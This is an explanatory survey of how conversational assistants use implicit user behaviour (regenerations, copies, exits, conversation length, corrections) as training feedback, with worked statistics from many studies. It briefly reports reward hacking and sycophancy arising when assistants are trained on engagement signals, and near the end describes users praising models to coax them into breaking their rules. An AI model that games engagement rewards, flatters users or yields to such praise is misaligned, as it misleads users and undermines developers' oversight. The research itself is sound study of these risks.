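# Implicit behavioral signals as per-user feedback in conversational assistants

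## What assistants record when users do not give ratings

A conversational assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers people's messages with text from a language model. Many of these products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but most people ignore them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant, rated about 0.6% of turns. Users leave a much fuller record without meaning to when they ask for a second version, copy a paragraph, complain, retype the question in other words, or close the window. An implicit signal is any such act during normal use that a developer reads as evidence about an answer, although the user did not offer it as a rating. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer.

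Papers differ on which signals they count as explicit. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users in the records of AI agents, classifies leaving a session as explicit, along with the thumbs-down. By the definition above, leaving is implicit, since someone who closes a window is not communicating a judgment to anyone. A message like "no, I said Tuesday" is also implicit, because the user sends it to get the right day, not to grade the assistant.

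### How judgments train an assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then adjust it with human judgments. In the usual method people see two answers to the same message and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a rating or signal and whose score then serves to train the assistant. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give the standard rule (the Bradley–Terry model) that links scores to choices. If the preferred answer has score r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, then

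Pr(the person prefers the first) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores predict that people choose each answer half the time. A one-point gap predicts that they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a three-point gap predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

After that, the reward model rates responses in place of people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing an answer the policy.

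The reward model's score does not have to come from a deliberate comparison. A developer could train the model to predict whether a user will copy a response or return the next day. But training the assistant to raise that score can increase the measured behavior without achieving what the developer wanted it to represent. This is called reward hacking. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that using whether the user replied as the signal led to more controversial messages than any other signal it compared. Sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in the same way.

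A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons also learns a single standard for a good answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a population in which 60% prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the formula above, a shared reward model that fits this population perfectly scores direct responses ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher for every user, so training pushes the assistant toward directness even for the 40% who prefer caveats. More comparisons from the same population would make the 0.4 estimate more precise but would not show which group a new user belongs to.

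To reflect individual preferences, the score has to depend on the user as well as the message and the answer, and some of the data has to come from that user. In one test, Xu and colleagues gave their model 12 labeled comparisons from each new person. Ordinary use yields far fewer. The average Cider Chat user produced around 97 turns, so if they rate 0.6% of turns, there is roughly one rating for every two people. Developers could ask for ratings more often, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that asking can be disruptive, which is why there is interest in using what people already do as feedback.

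### Satisfaction, preference, engagement and benefit

It matters which outcome a signal is meant to measure. Satisfaction is the user's own judgment, at the time, of how well an answer or conversation served them. Preference is comparative, so a user can be content with two answers, or annoyed by both, and still prefer one. Engagement is the amount of use, measured in messages sent, time spent or return visits. Retention is whether a user is still active after a set period, such as 30 days. Long-term benefit is whether the person is better off later for having used the assistant. For example, a student whose essay the assistant wrote may be satisfied and come back every week without learning anything.

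OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, which makes time spent a poor target. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to useful things. Return visits are then a surrogate, a short-term measure used in place of a long-term outcome. But they are also a form of engagement, and people return to many things that do them no good.

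### Where the idea came from

The practice is older than language models. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* traces it to InfoScope, a 1993 filter for internet discussion groups that considered whether a reader opened, saved, deleted or replied to a message. In 1994, Morita and Shinoda had eight people rate every article they read in such groups for six weeks, about 8,000 articles. Kelly and Teevan's review of this early work, *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, reports that the participants spent longer on articles they found interesting, but that saving, replying to or copying an article was unrelated to interest. The best cutoff was 20 seconds of reading, which identified 30% of the interesting articles with 70% precision.

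Web search engines later learned from clicks, and recommender systems from purchases and viewing. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a television recommender that faced a problem assistants also have. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and a viewer who "watched" it may have been asleep. The paper therefore separates preference from confidence. Any viewing counts as a preference, and the confidence weight is 1 + 40r, where r is the number of full viewings. A show nobody in the household has watched counts as "no preference" with weight 1, one full viewing counts as a preference with weight 41, and two count as a preference with weight 81. Repeated viewing increases confidence that the viewer likes the show but does not show that the viewer likes it more, because people may watch a favorite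 film once and a tolerable series every week.

Search engines rely mainly on clicks for implicit feedback, but assistants mostly lack them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) points out that users rarely follow links in an assistant's answer, and it is unclear what it means when they do. Developers therefore have to use other events as feedback.

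### The main signals

| Signal | Event in the log | Usual reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | User requests another answer to the same message | The answer was poor | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Copy | User presses the copy button or copies selected text | The answer was useful | The user wants to show a colleague the mistake in it |
| Edit | User changes the assistant's text inside the product | The text fell short | The user is adding details only they could know |
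| Rephrase | User words an earlier request anew, with the same intent | The assistant misunderstood | The user noticed that their own wording was vague |
| Follow-up correction | User's message says or implies what was wrong with the previous answer | The answer contained a fault | The user has changed their mind about what they want |
| Abandonment | User leaves without a further message, satisfied or not | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |
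| Conversation length | Number of messages, or minutes, in one conversation | The user was interested | The assistant needed many attempts |
| Return visit | User opens the product again within a set period | The product is useful | Habit, or an employer that pays for only one assistant |

Some of these signals are timestamped button presses. Rephrases and corrections are only text, so a program must first identify them. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a large Chinese assistant by flagging messages that shared most of their words with the preceding request, matching complaints against fixed patterns, and then having a language model check the matches. Detection can therefore introduce errors before anyone interprets the signal.

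The same behavior can plausibly indicate satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described abandoning a task if it isn't working within 15 to 20 minutes, while *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) warns that users may leave because they have their answer and see no reason to comment. Both exits look the same in the log. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies two different cases as "re-attempt without feedback". In the first, a user repeats a request with the word "best" added, apparently unimpressed. In the second, a user who has just received a batch of summer-camp themes asks for 20 more, perhaps because they were good.

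The interface can also reverse what a signal means. Search researchers usually treat more than 30 seconds spent on a page after a web search as a good sign for that page. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied search pages that open with an AI-written summary. On those pages, the same 30 seconds may mean that the summary failed and the reader had to look elsewhere, or that the summary made the reader curious.

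### One cover letter

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter for a museum job and gets version A. She regenerates it twice, getting B and then C, and presses the copy button under C. Then she types "shorter". The assistant produces version D, and the log ends.

We can conclude from the log that she asked for another version after both A and B, and that she used C elsewhere, if only as raw material. We can also conclude that when she typed "shorter", she wanted a text shorter than C.

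A and B were not necessarily bad, since she may have decided on three drafts before she began. She saw the letters in only one order, so copying C does not show that she would have chosen it over A if A had come last. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to score users' reactions, giving 20 when an attempt missed one part of the request and 80 when it is acceptable or the user is building on it. "Shorter" is the clearest evidence here, yet it could earn either score. The paper's instructions treat silence, and moving on without a word, as no clear verdict. This seems the right way to treat her exit, since she may have copied D with the keyboard, which a log of button presses misses, or trimmed C herself without waiting for D.

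A developer could still extract three training comparisons from this minute of use: C over A, C over B, and D over C. The last is particularly weak because C and D answer different messages, since "shorter" came between them, and she never reacted to D.

The user who asked for a shorter letter may like short texts, or the application form may have had a 250-word limit. If she also asks for shorter emails, summaries and recipes over the next month, a general preference becomes more likely, though she could be reading all of them on a phone. The log does not show whether the letter got her an interview.

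### Noise and confounding

Behavior depends on satisfaction, but also on the task, the interface and the user's habits, and the log contains only the behavior. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a simple version of the problem for copying:

Y = Y\* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y\* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act at all. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy from casual chat, however much they enjoy it, so a missing copy does not mean the user disliked the answer. The equation also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike. That assumption is too strong, since copying was unrelated to interest in the 1994 newsgroup study, though the study had only eight readers.

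The probability that a given reaction enters the log is its propensity. (The word also covers the probability that the system showed a given answer in the first place.) Unequal propensities can do a lot of damage, as a case with invented numbers shows. Say users like exactly half the answers of model A and half those of model B, on every kind of task. They copy 60% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the casual ones. The company sends mostly factual questions to A, 80% of its traffic, and mostly casual ones to B, whose traffic is only 20% factual. The copy rates are then

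A: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 24.5%

B: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 8%

A looks three times as good as B, and users like them equally.

Random noise, such as a slipped finger, a ringing phone or a user's generous mood, affects the estimate less as data accumulates. With 100 answers from each model, this noise gives the gap between the two copy rates a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With a million answers from each, the standard error falls to 0.05 points. Slips that affect good and bad answers alike stay in the totals but do not change which model comes out ahead. More data of the same kind does not correct for the type of task, which is a confounder because it affects both which answer the system shows and how the user behaves. The estimate therefore becomes more precise but converges on a gap of 16.5 points when the true difference in liking is zero.

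Comparing the models separately on factual questions, where both have a copy rate of 30%, and on casual chat, where both have a rate of 2.5%, would remove this error. That works only if the company knows which type each conversation was. It may be able to sort factual questions from chat, but it is unlikely to know who was in a hurry or had a word limit to meet.

Noise is much harder to remove from one person's data. If an average Cider Chat user's 97 turns were split evenly between A and B, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the developer could detect only a big difference. One person's record does have an advantage over a crowd's, because comparing someone with their own past behavior cancels out their fixed habits. Differences between tasks remain, however, if the person uses one model at work and the other in the evening.

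## Regenerations, copies, exits and conversation length in deployed assistants

Companies seldom publish how often people regenerate, copy or leave. One of the fuller public accounts comes from Tencent, whose staff built UXBench from the logs of users who opted in. In a random sample of 400,000 turns, Hong and colleagues found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare compared with other actions. They then searched 40,000 conversations for signs of dissatisfaction.

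| Sign | Count | Per dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the previous request | 10,337 | 159 |
| Rephrase | 4,773 | 73 |
| Skim (a reply too fast for reading) | 756 | 12 |
| Complaint | 199 | 3 |
| Dismissal | 187 | 3 |
| Press of the dislike button | 65 | 1 |

Repeats and rephrases make up 93% of the total, so pooling all six signs would mostly measure repetition. Some of that repetition may not indicate a problem, since the assistant also supports role-play, where a scene might call for nearly the same line twice. The language model that checks the matches can only infer the user's motive from the text.

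A skim has an exact definition. If Δ is the number of seconds between the answer and the user's next message, and n is the number of characters in the answer, the program flags the turn when

Δ/n < 0.15 and Δ < 30.

For an answer of 120 characters, the first condition allows 18 seconds, so the rule counts a user who replies after 12 seconds as skimming, but not one who replies after 20. The badly received answers in the benchmark averaged 836 characters. At that length the first condition would allow 125 seconds, but the 30-second limit applies instead. A user who replies after 40 seconds is therefore not flagged, despite spending about half as long on each character as the 12-second user did. Because the 30-second limit applies to all answers over 200 characters, the rule is weakest on long answers, and wordiness was the most common fault among the badly received ones (34%).

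The interval also includes typing time, so someone who skims the answer and then writes a long reply looks like a careful reader. A fast reply doesn't necessarily mean the answer was bad. In Chang and colleagues' eye-tracking data, people focused mostly on the early part of an answer, and the opening line may have been all they needed.

### Predicting reactions from the text

Hong and colleagues also tested whether language models could tell from a conversation how the user had reacted to an answer, using 1,000 well-received answers and 1,000 badly received ones. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 26 models not trained for this task, with 75.3% correct, but it recognized 89.1% of the well-received answers and only 61.5% of the badly received ones. All 26 models recognized well-received answers more often than badly received ones. The gap was largest for DeepSeek V3, which labeled nearly all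 answers well received and so recognized 99.7% of the well-received answers but only 11.6% of the badly received ones.

A model that the team trained on about 17,000 likes and dislikes reached 77.2% accuracy, correctly classifying 82.1% of liked answers and 72.4% of disliked ones. It was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.7 and more even across the two classes, with a larger gain in spotting disliked answers. It would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where bad answers are presumably rarer than in the test. If one answer in ten displeased its user, the model would flag 23% of answers (0.1 × 0.724 + 0.9 × 0.179), and fewer than a third of those flags would be right.

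Three customer-service professionals judged 50 cases each and got between 66% and 74% right. These scores are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that part of what displeased users was not visible in the text. Some of it may depend on the individual user. When the prompt told models to infer the user's expertise, goal and mood before judging, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points across five models, while prompts for general reasoning gave no consistent gain.

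### Regeneration

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and mentors. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) define the app's retry rate as the share of responses that users regenerate at least once. They assume that a regenerated response was unsatisfactory and that any other response was reasonable.

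Both assumptions are doubtful. Someone reading interactive fiction may enjoy a scene and regenerate it to see how else it could have gone. Someone else may get a poor reply and type a correction or put up with it instead of regenerating. The measure also counts only whether a user regenerated at all, so it treats one regeneration the same as ten.

The interface also affects how often users press the regenerate button. In the system that *On the usability of generative AI* (2025) tested, the regenerate icon appears below the finished answer, beside icons for copying, sharing, deleting and reading aloud. The study asked participants to imagine that they were dissatisfied with an answer and wanted another style, then regenerate it, so their presses are not evidence of why people use the button in ordinary life. The test system in *Feedback by Design* gives users a template for regenerating with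 only the changes they have highlighted. A user who presses that has accepted most of the answer and is using regeneration to edit it. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns developers that even small interface changes can noticeably alter the amount and kind of implicit feedback they receive.

The user's next action could help separate the motives for regenerating. A user who looks at three versions and goes back to the first was probably comparing them, while one who complains after the second was probably unhappy with both. No public study appears to sort regenerations this way or to ask users why they regenerated at the time they did it. Chai released 50 million partial conversations with regenerations marked, but these come from an entertainment app and do not include users' reasons.

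Outsiders cannot easily study these signals because the companies hold the logs. For *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers analyzed about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations and another 100,000 in which users had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They published summary figures by occupation and work activity, but legal and privacy obligations prevented them from releasing the conversations.

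### Copying

Copying looks like better evidence than regeneration, since people seldom copy text they have no use for. But copying an answer doesn't always mean the user liked it. Hong and colleagues point out that users share an answer either because they are pleased with it or to complain about it, and the same goes for copying. A user might also paste an answer into a second assistant to check it.

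The task affects copying at least as much. According to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat is editing text, and about 10% is asking general questions. Users have to put an edited paragraph back into the document or email it came from, so they may copy a mediocre version and fix it by hand, whereas they may only need to read the answer to a quick question. A button that inserted the edited text directly into the document would reduce copying without changing users' opinions of the text.

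Wang and colleagues, whose equation for copying separates liking from the disposition to act, did not have copy logs either. They took three datasets of rated answers and simulated which of the liked answers a user would copy. They then trained reward models in two ways. The simple way treats every uncopied answer as disliked. Their own method estimates the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer and the probability that the user was disposed to act, then uses both to count the answer as partly liked and partly disliked. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the reward model trained the simple way explained 15% of the variance in the true labels, and the one trained with their method explained 52%.

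The advantage depended on how often users copied the answers they liked. The gap between the two methods was about 65 percentage points of variance when they copied only 10% of those answers, and about 10 points when they copied 90%. Treating an uncopied answer as disliked therefore does the most harm when people rarely copy. But the simulated users never copied an answer they disliked, so the experiment did not test copying in order to complain.

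Following copied text after it leaves the chat would help show how people use it. *RelianceScope* (2026) did this with students who used a chatbot while solving programming problems. The system saved a snapshot of the student's code three seconds after each new change, and it logged any single edit of more than two characters to catch pasting. Researchers could then see a message alongside what the student did with the code afterwards. Even so, three researchers who classified how students used the responses agreed only 71.6% of the time in their fourth round. For general assistants, no public dataset appears to link presses of the copy button to either what happened to the text later or the user's own judgment of it.

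### Abandonment

Web search companies faced the problem of ambiguous exits long before chatbots. They tended to count a search without a click as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends because the results page gave the user what they needed. They sampled searches from the United States, Japan and China after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

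They first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. This was true of 19% to 32% of abandoned searches on computers and 32% to 55% on phones, depending on the country. These figures are upper bounds. They then looked at the pages Google had returned and judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of those cases on computers and 70% on phones. Among the searches that ended without a click, someone who typed "1 USD in GBP" would have seen the exchange rate and could leave satisfied, but someone who asked for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport would not have found it.

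Google's researchers had only the queries, but for *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed whole search sessions, including video recordings. The search engine they studied now answers many questions on the page. The judges decided that 53.2% of 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded and that 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click had failed. The sample overrepresents phone sessions and sessions with several searches, which are harder to interpret, so these are not the rates in ordinary traffic. The judges also inferred success from the sessions without asking the searchers.

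The team used these judgments to train a model that combines behavioral signals. It counts time on the results page toward success if the person does not immediately scroll down, scan far down the page or later reword the search in a way that suggests struggle. On searches without a click, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 45% for an earlier rule and 50% for guessing. Context clearly helps, but much ambiguity remains even with scrolling and timing data.

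Almost any exit from a chat would count as abandonment in the search sense, because the answer appears in the conversation and there is usually nothing to click. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave access to ChatGPT. Users sent another message after only 17.6% of first replies, compared with 73.5% of later ones. Leaving after the first reply probably doesn't always mean failure, since it is hard to believe that ChatGPT failed at the first attempt more than four times in five.

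What happens before or after an exit can make it more informative. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after a poor reply to the complaint, compared with a usual exit rate of 26.5% after a later reply in WildChat. The products differ, and the proper comparison would be with good replies to complaints, but an exit after a complaint is much stronger evidence of failure than an exit alone. *Feedback by Design* describes users who abandon a chat and start again when their feedback goes wrong, so a new conversation that repeats the request a minute later also suggests that the old one failed.

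Waiting can also drive people away, whatever the answer contains. This effect is hard to measure because slow answers tend to be long or to address hard questions. Chen and colleagues dealt with this on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and can vote for the better answer. For each answer, they calculated how much longer it took than usual for that model and length. They then used other visitors' delays with the same model on the same day, since a busy provider slows everyone's answers regardless of what they asked.

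Doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of conversations, and in the slowest tenth the median wait was 111 seconds. Comparing fast and slow conversations by the same visitor gave a similar result, so an early exit in one person's log may be a reaction to the provider's slow servers on a busy evening. The wait had no detectable effect on which answer visitors voted for.

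### Conversation length

Irvine and colleagues measure length as the average number of user messages in a session, assuming that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. This is plausible for an entertainment app, but when someone is trying to fix a spreadsheet, a long conversation may mean that the first five answers did not work. Tencent counted an average of 0.38 repeats and rephrases per conversation, which gives an idea of how much failed answers might add to length. Apart from those the program misclassified, each is an extra message that a better answer might have made unnecessary.

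The conversations behind UXBench's 1,000 well-received answers averaged 5.2 turns, and those behind its 1,000 badly received answers averaged 5.1. In this set, conversation length is a very poor indicator of whether the user liked the answer, but Hong and colleagues filtered the cases for quality, so they are not a random sample of traffic.

Another comparison comes from compar:IA, which sometimes saved money by replaying a stored answer. Replayed answers filled the screen almost at once, while fresh ones appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched the model write it and 29% when the site replayed it. Visitors called the replayed text less complete and more often incorrect, although the words were identical. Replays had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked a second question, but few were likely to ask one because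 many of the questions were short and assigned, and only 8.8% did. Still, replays greatly changed how people judged an answer and hardly changed the length of the conversation, while a slow server had the opposite effect.

Training for longer conversations and training for fewer regenerations also had different effects in a 30-day test on Chai. The system generated several candidate replies and sent the one that a reward model scored highest. A reward model trained to predict that the user would continue raised conversation length by 23.6% and retention at day 30 by 12.1%. One trained to predict that the user would not regenerate raised length by only 3.6% but retention by 24.7%. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the difference between them is less certain than it looks, but it suggests that the replies that prolong a conversation are not always those that bring people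 back.

Delay shortens conversations here as well. When Chai added one second to each response, average conversation length fell by 3%, and adding two seconds cut it by 6%. A difference in conversation length between a fast model and a slow one would therefore partly reflect their speeds.

Conversation length depends on where the developer decides one session ends and the next begins. Hwang and colleagues end a search session after 30 minutes of inactivity, while Li and colleagues waited 24 hours before they called a search abandoned. If a user asks for a recipe, cooks for 45 minutes and comes back with a question about the sauce, this counts as two short sessions and an exit under the 30-minute rule, and as one longer conversation under the 24-hour rule.

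## Corrections and complaints in users' follow-up messages

A user's messages sometimes show why they kept writing, which the number of messages does not. A user who types "no, I said Tuesday" has identified an error, while leaving the conversation would only suggest that there was one. Researchers look for such remarks by reading each message a user sends after the first and deciding whether it reacts to the assistant's previous answer.

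### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts these reactions into one positive and four negative kinds. The table gives an invented example of each that could follow a request for trains to Leeds on Tuesday morning.

| Kind | What the user does | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Confirms that the answer was good, or gives thanks | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |
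| Rephrasing | Repeats the request or words it anew | "Which trains reach Leeds before noon on Tuesday?" | 37 |
| Error with correction | Points out a fault and how to fix it | "No, I said Tuesday, not Monday" | 18 |
| Error without correction | Points out a fault and nothing more | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Do I have to change trains?" | 24 |

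The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations that had more than one turn and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223, with 101 cases in all. A second annotator reread part of the sample, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on which messages contained feedback. (Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.) Where both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

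Rephrasing was the most common kind, and developers of voice assistants also look for it in speech. Corrections are more useful to developers because they can show what the answer should have been. The scheme treats a request for clarification as mildly negative, since it suggests that the answer was roughly right but incomplete.

Praise was rare. When the team later searched the whole collection automatically, it found about 15 negative reactions for each positive one. The researchers' explanation is that correcting an assistant may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gains them little. A missing "thank you" is therefore very weak evidence of a bad answer. A missing complaint is not good evidence that the answer was good either, because complaining takes effort. A participant in *Feedback by Design* said that it is hard to explain why a response is wrong.

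### Where feedback occurs in a conversation

Liu and colleagues used the same scheme but labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of the researchers separately labeled about half of the conversations to check their agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for separating feedback from other messages and 0.74 for choosing between positive, negative and none. They agreed less when they used all five kinds of feedback plus "none", with a kappa of 0.60.

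The share of messages with feedback rose later in the conversation. (The LMSYS column has 74 conversations because the team dropped one with a faulty label.)

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

These are not the rates in ordinary traffic. The LMSYS sample contains only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Including the 146 conversations in which they found none lowers the share at the second message from 58% to about 20%. The WildChat sample was random but small.

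The rise could also occur without answers getting worse, because users who got what they wanted after one or two answers have left, and late messages come disproportionately from conversations that went badly. Misunderstandings also tend to follow one another. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that 12% of turns in WildChat signaled a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns immediately after another such turn. Ten complaints in one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence than one complaint in each of ten conversations.

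The two collections also have different users. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and many of its users are testing the models with odd or poorly defined tasks. WildChat's users mostly brought their own work, with longer and more complex requests. A tester can learn something about the model from a wrong answer and move on, but someone who needs a working spreadsheet has to keep correcting the model. This may be why feedback was so much more common at the second message in WildChat.

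### Corrections, new requirements and next steps

If a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and replies "make it vegan", the reply is a correction if the first message asked for a vegan dish. Otherwise, the user may have added a requirement, or may want both versions because they are cooking for vegans and meat-eaters. If they want both, the bacon recipe was fine and the reply is the next step of the task.

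In software work too, a follow-up request may or may not be a correction. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (an assistant that edits files and runs commands) for a login button, gets a gray one, and replies "change the button color to blue". That is a correction if the developer had already asked for blue. It is a new requirement if the developer saw the gray and decided against it, and a next step if the developer had always planned to choose colors after placing the button. Earlier messages can show whether the developer had asked for blue, but they usually can't separate the other two cases, which depend on what the developer had in mind.

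Researchers use conflicting rules to classify such cases. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) counts a user's later remark that a pasta recipe should be vegan as an error with a correction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 229,000 prompts from developers using coding agents, classifies the blue button request as routine. But it counts "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction, even if the agent did exactly what the developer first asked. Shaikh and colleagues treat "Can you make it longer?" as a sign of success because it builds on the previous answer. Liu and colleagues, however, treat a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the answer fell short.

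Reported rates depend heavily on what a study counts as feedback. Shaikh and colleagues classified 18% of user turns in WildChat and Bing Chat as repairs (direct corrections of a misunderstanding) and 5% as reformulations. Liu and colleagues used a looser standard and found feedback in 92% of the follow-up messages in their WildChat sample. The samples also differ, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

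Clear rules help annotators agree. Baumann and colleagues refined their rules until two annotators labeled ten examples identically. The two then reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a prompt pushed back against the agent and 0.83 on the type of pushback. Under these rules, developers using the agent Claude Code pushed back in about 46% of prompts. This count is reliable, but the category also includes prompts from developers who had changed their minds.

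### What detectors miss

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers use a language model to find feedback in them. They measure its performance by precision, the share of flagged messages that contain feedback, and recall, the share of messages containing feedback that the model flags.

The 2024 detector of Don-Yehiya and colleagues flagged 134 passages in the conversations they had labeled by hand. Of these, 58 were right, for a precision of 43% and, with 101 real cases, a recall of 58%. Some of the errors were debatable. One user asked how the chatbot worked and then "Can I make you on my own computer?", which the detector labeled a request for clarification and the annotator a new request. Asking the model how confident it was did not help, because it gave the top score to more than 96% of its findings. When the researchers removed the five categories and asked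 for anything that revealed satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotators' cases.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples and tested it with GPT-4o-mini on their fully labeled conversations. Precision was 61% and recall 36%. Their results correspond to the following counts per 1,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contains feedback | 241 | 431 |
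| Contains none | 153 | 175 |

A developer who relied on the detector would report feedback in 39% of messages, when the true figure was 67%. If precision and recall are known, the developer can correct the rate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall = 39.4% × 0.611 / 0.359 ≈ 67%.

The 2024 detector instead overcounts, flagging 134 passages when there were 101 real cases. Missed cases lower a measured rate and false alarms raise it, so whether the rate is too high or too low depends on which error is more common.

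The correction works only if the detector performs as well on new conversations as it did on the test set. Precision falls when feedback is rarer, and recall may differ between people. Suppose a blunt user and a polite user each complain in 30% of their messages, and the detector catches 60% of the blunt user's complaints but only 20% of the polite user's. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rates would be 18% and 6%, and the polite user would seem much easier to please. Even with equal recall, a single user's record is unreliable. If a user complains three times in a month and the detector has a 36% chance of catching each complaint, it misses all three about a quarter of the time.

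The figures of 61% and 36% are uncertain. By the counts above, the detector flagged 47% of messages without feedback and only 36% of those with it, so a flagged message would be slightly less likely to contain feedback. The same paper reports 42% accuracy on two labels and 55% on three. Merging labels can only remove errors, so the two results cannot come from the same predictions counted in the same way. The counts by position in the conversation also imply that 83% of messages contained feedback, rather than 67%.

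Newer models do better, at least on programming. In Baumann and colleagues' test on 100 prompts, GPT-5.4 was right 83% of the time about whether the developer was pushing back. Because each judgment requires the whole preceding conversation, they labeled the full collection with a much cheaper model, Qwen 3.5 9B, which scored 79%. The 46% pushback rate therefore comes from a model that misjudged about one in five test prompts.

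Detector errors can also hide real differences between groups. The 2024 detector found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn and in 454 of the first 1,000 from LMSYS, although the hand labels suggest a much larger gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the similar counts as a sign that feedback is equally common in both datasets. More than half of the detector's flags were wrong in testing, so that conclusion seems too strong.

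A system can give less weight to ambiguous signs. *TRACE* multiplies the detector's confidence by 1 for a correction, 0.8 for a repeated request and 0.5 for an expression of frustration, then takes the highest result. Frustration detected with full confidence therefore scores 0.5, less than a correction detected with 60% confidence. The developers chose these weights in advance.

Even a perfect complaint detector would miss dissatisfied users who do not complain. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The best method for detecting these messages scored 33% on precision averaged over all levels of recall, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message and 20% when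 also given the preceding answer. In one of the errors caused by the added context, a programmer had moved on to another piece of code, and the model apparently treated the change of topic as displeasure.

### What else affects praise and complaints

A reaction can depend on the request as much as on the answer. Liu and colleagues used an automatic rater to score the toxicity of 6,000 user messages, split evenly between those that led to praise, those that led to complaints and a random sample. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. The researchers also read examples and found users praising the assistant for answering requests it should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it to break its own rules. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

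*WildReward* (2026), which examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, found that users also complained about correct refusals. Such complaints are probably a small share of the total, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were no more common before complaints.

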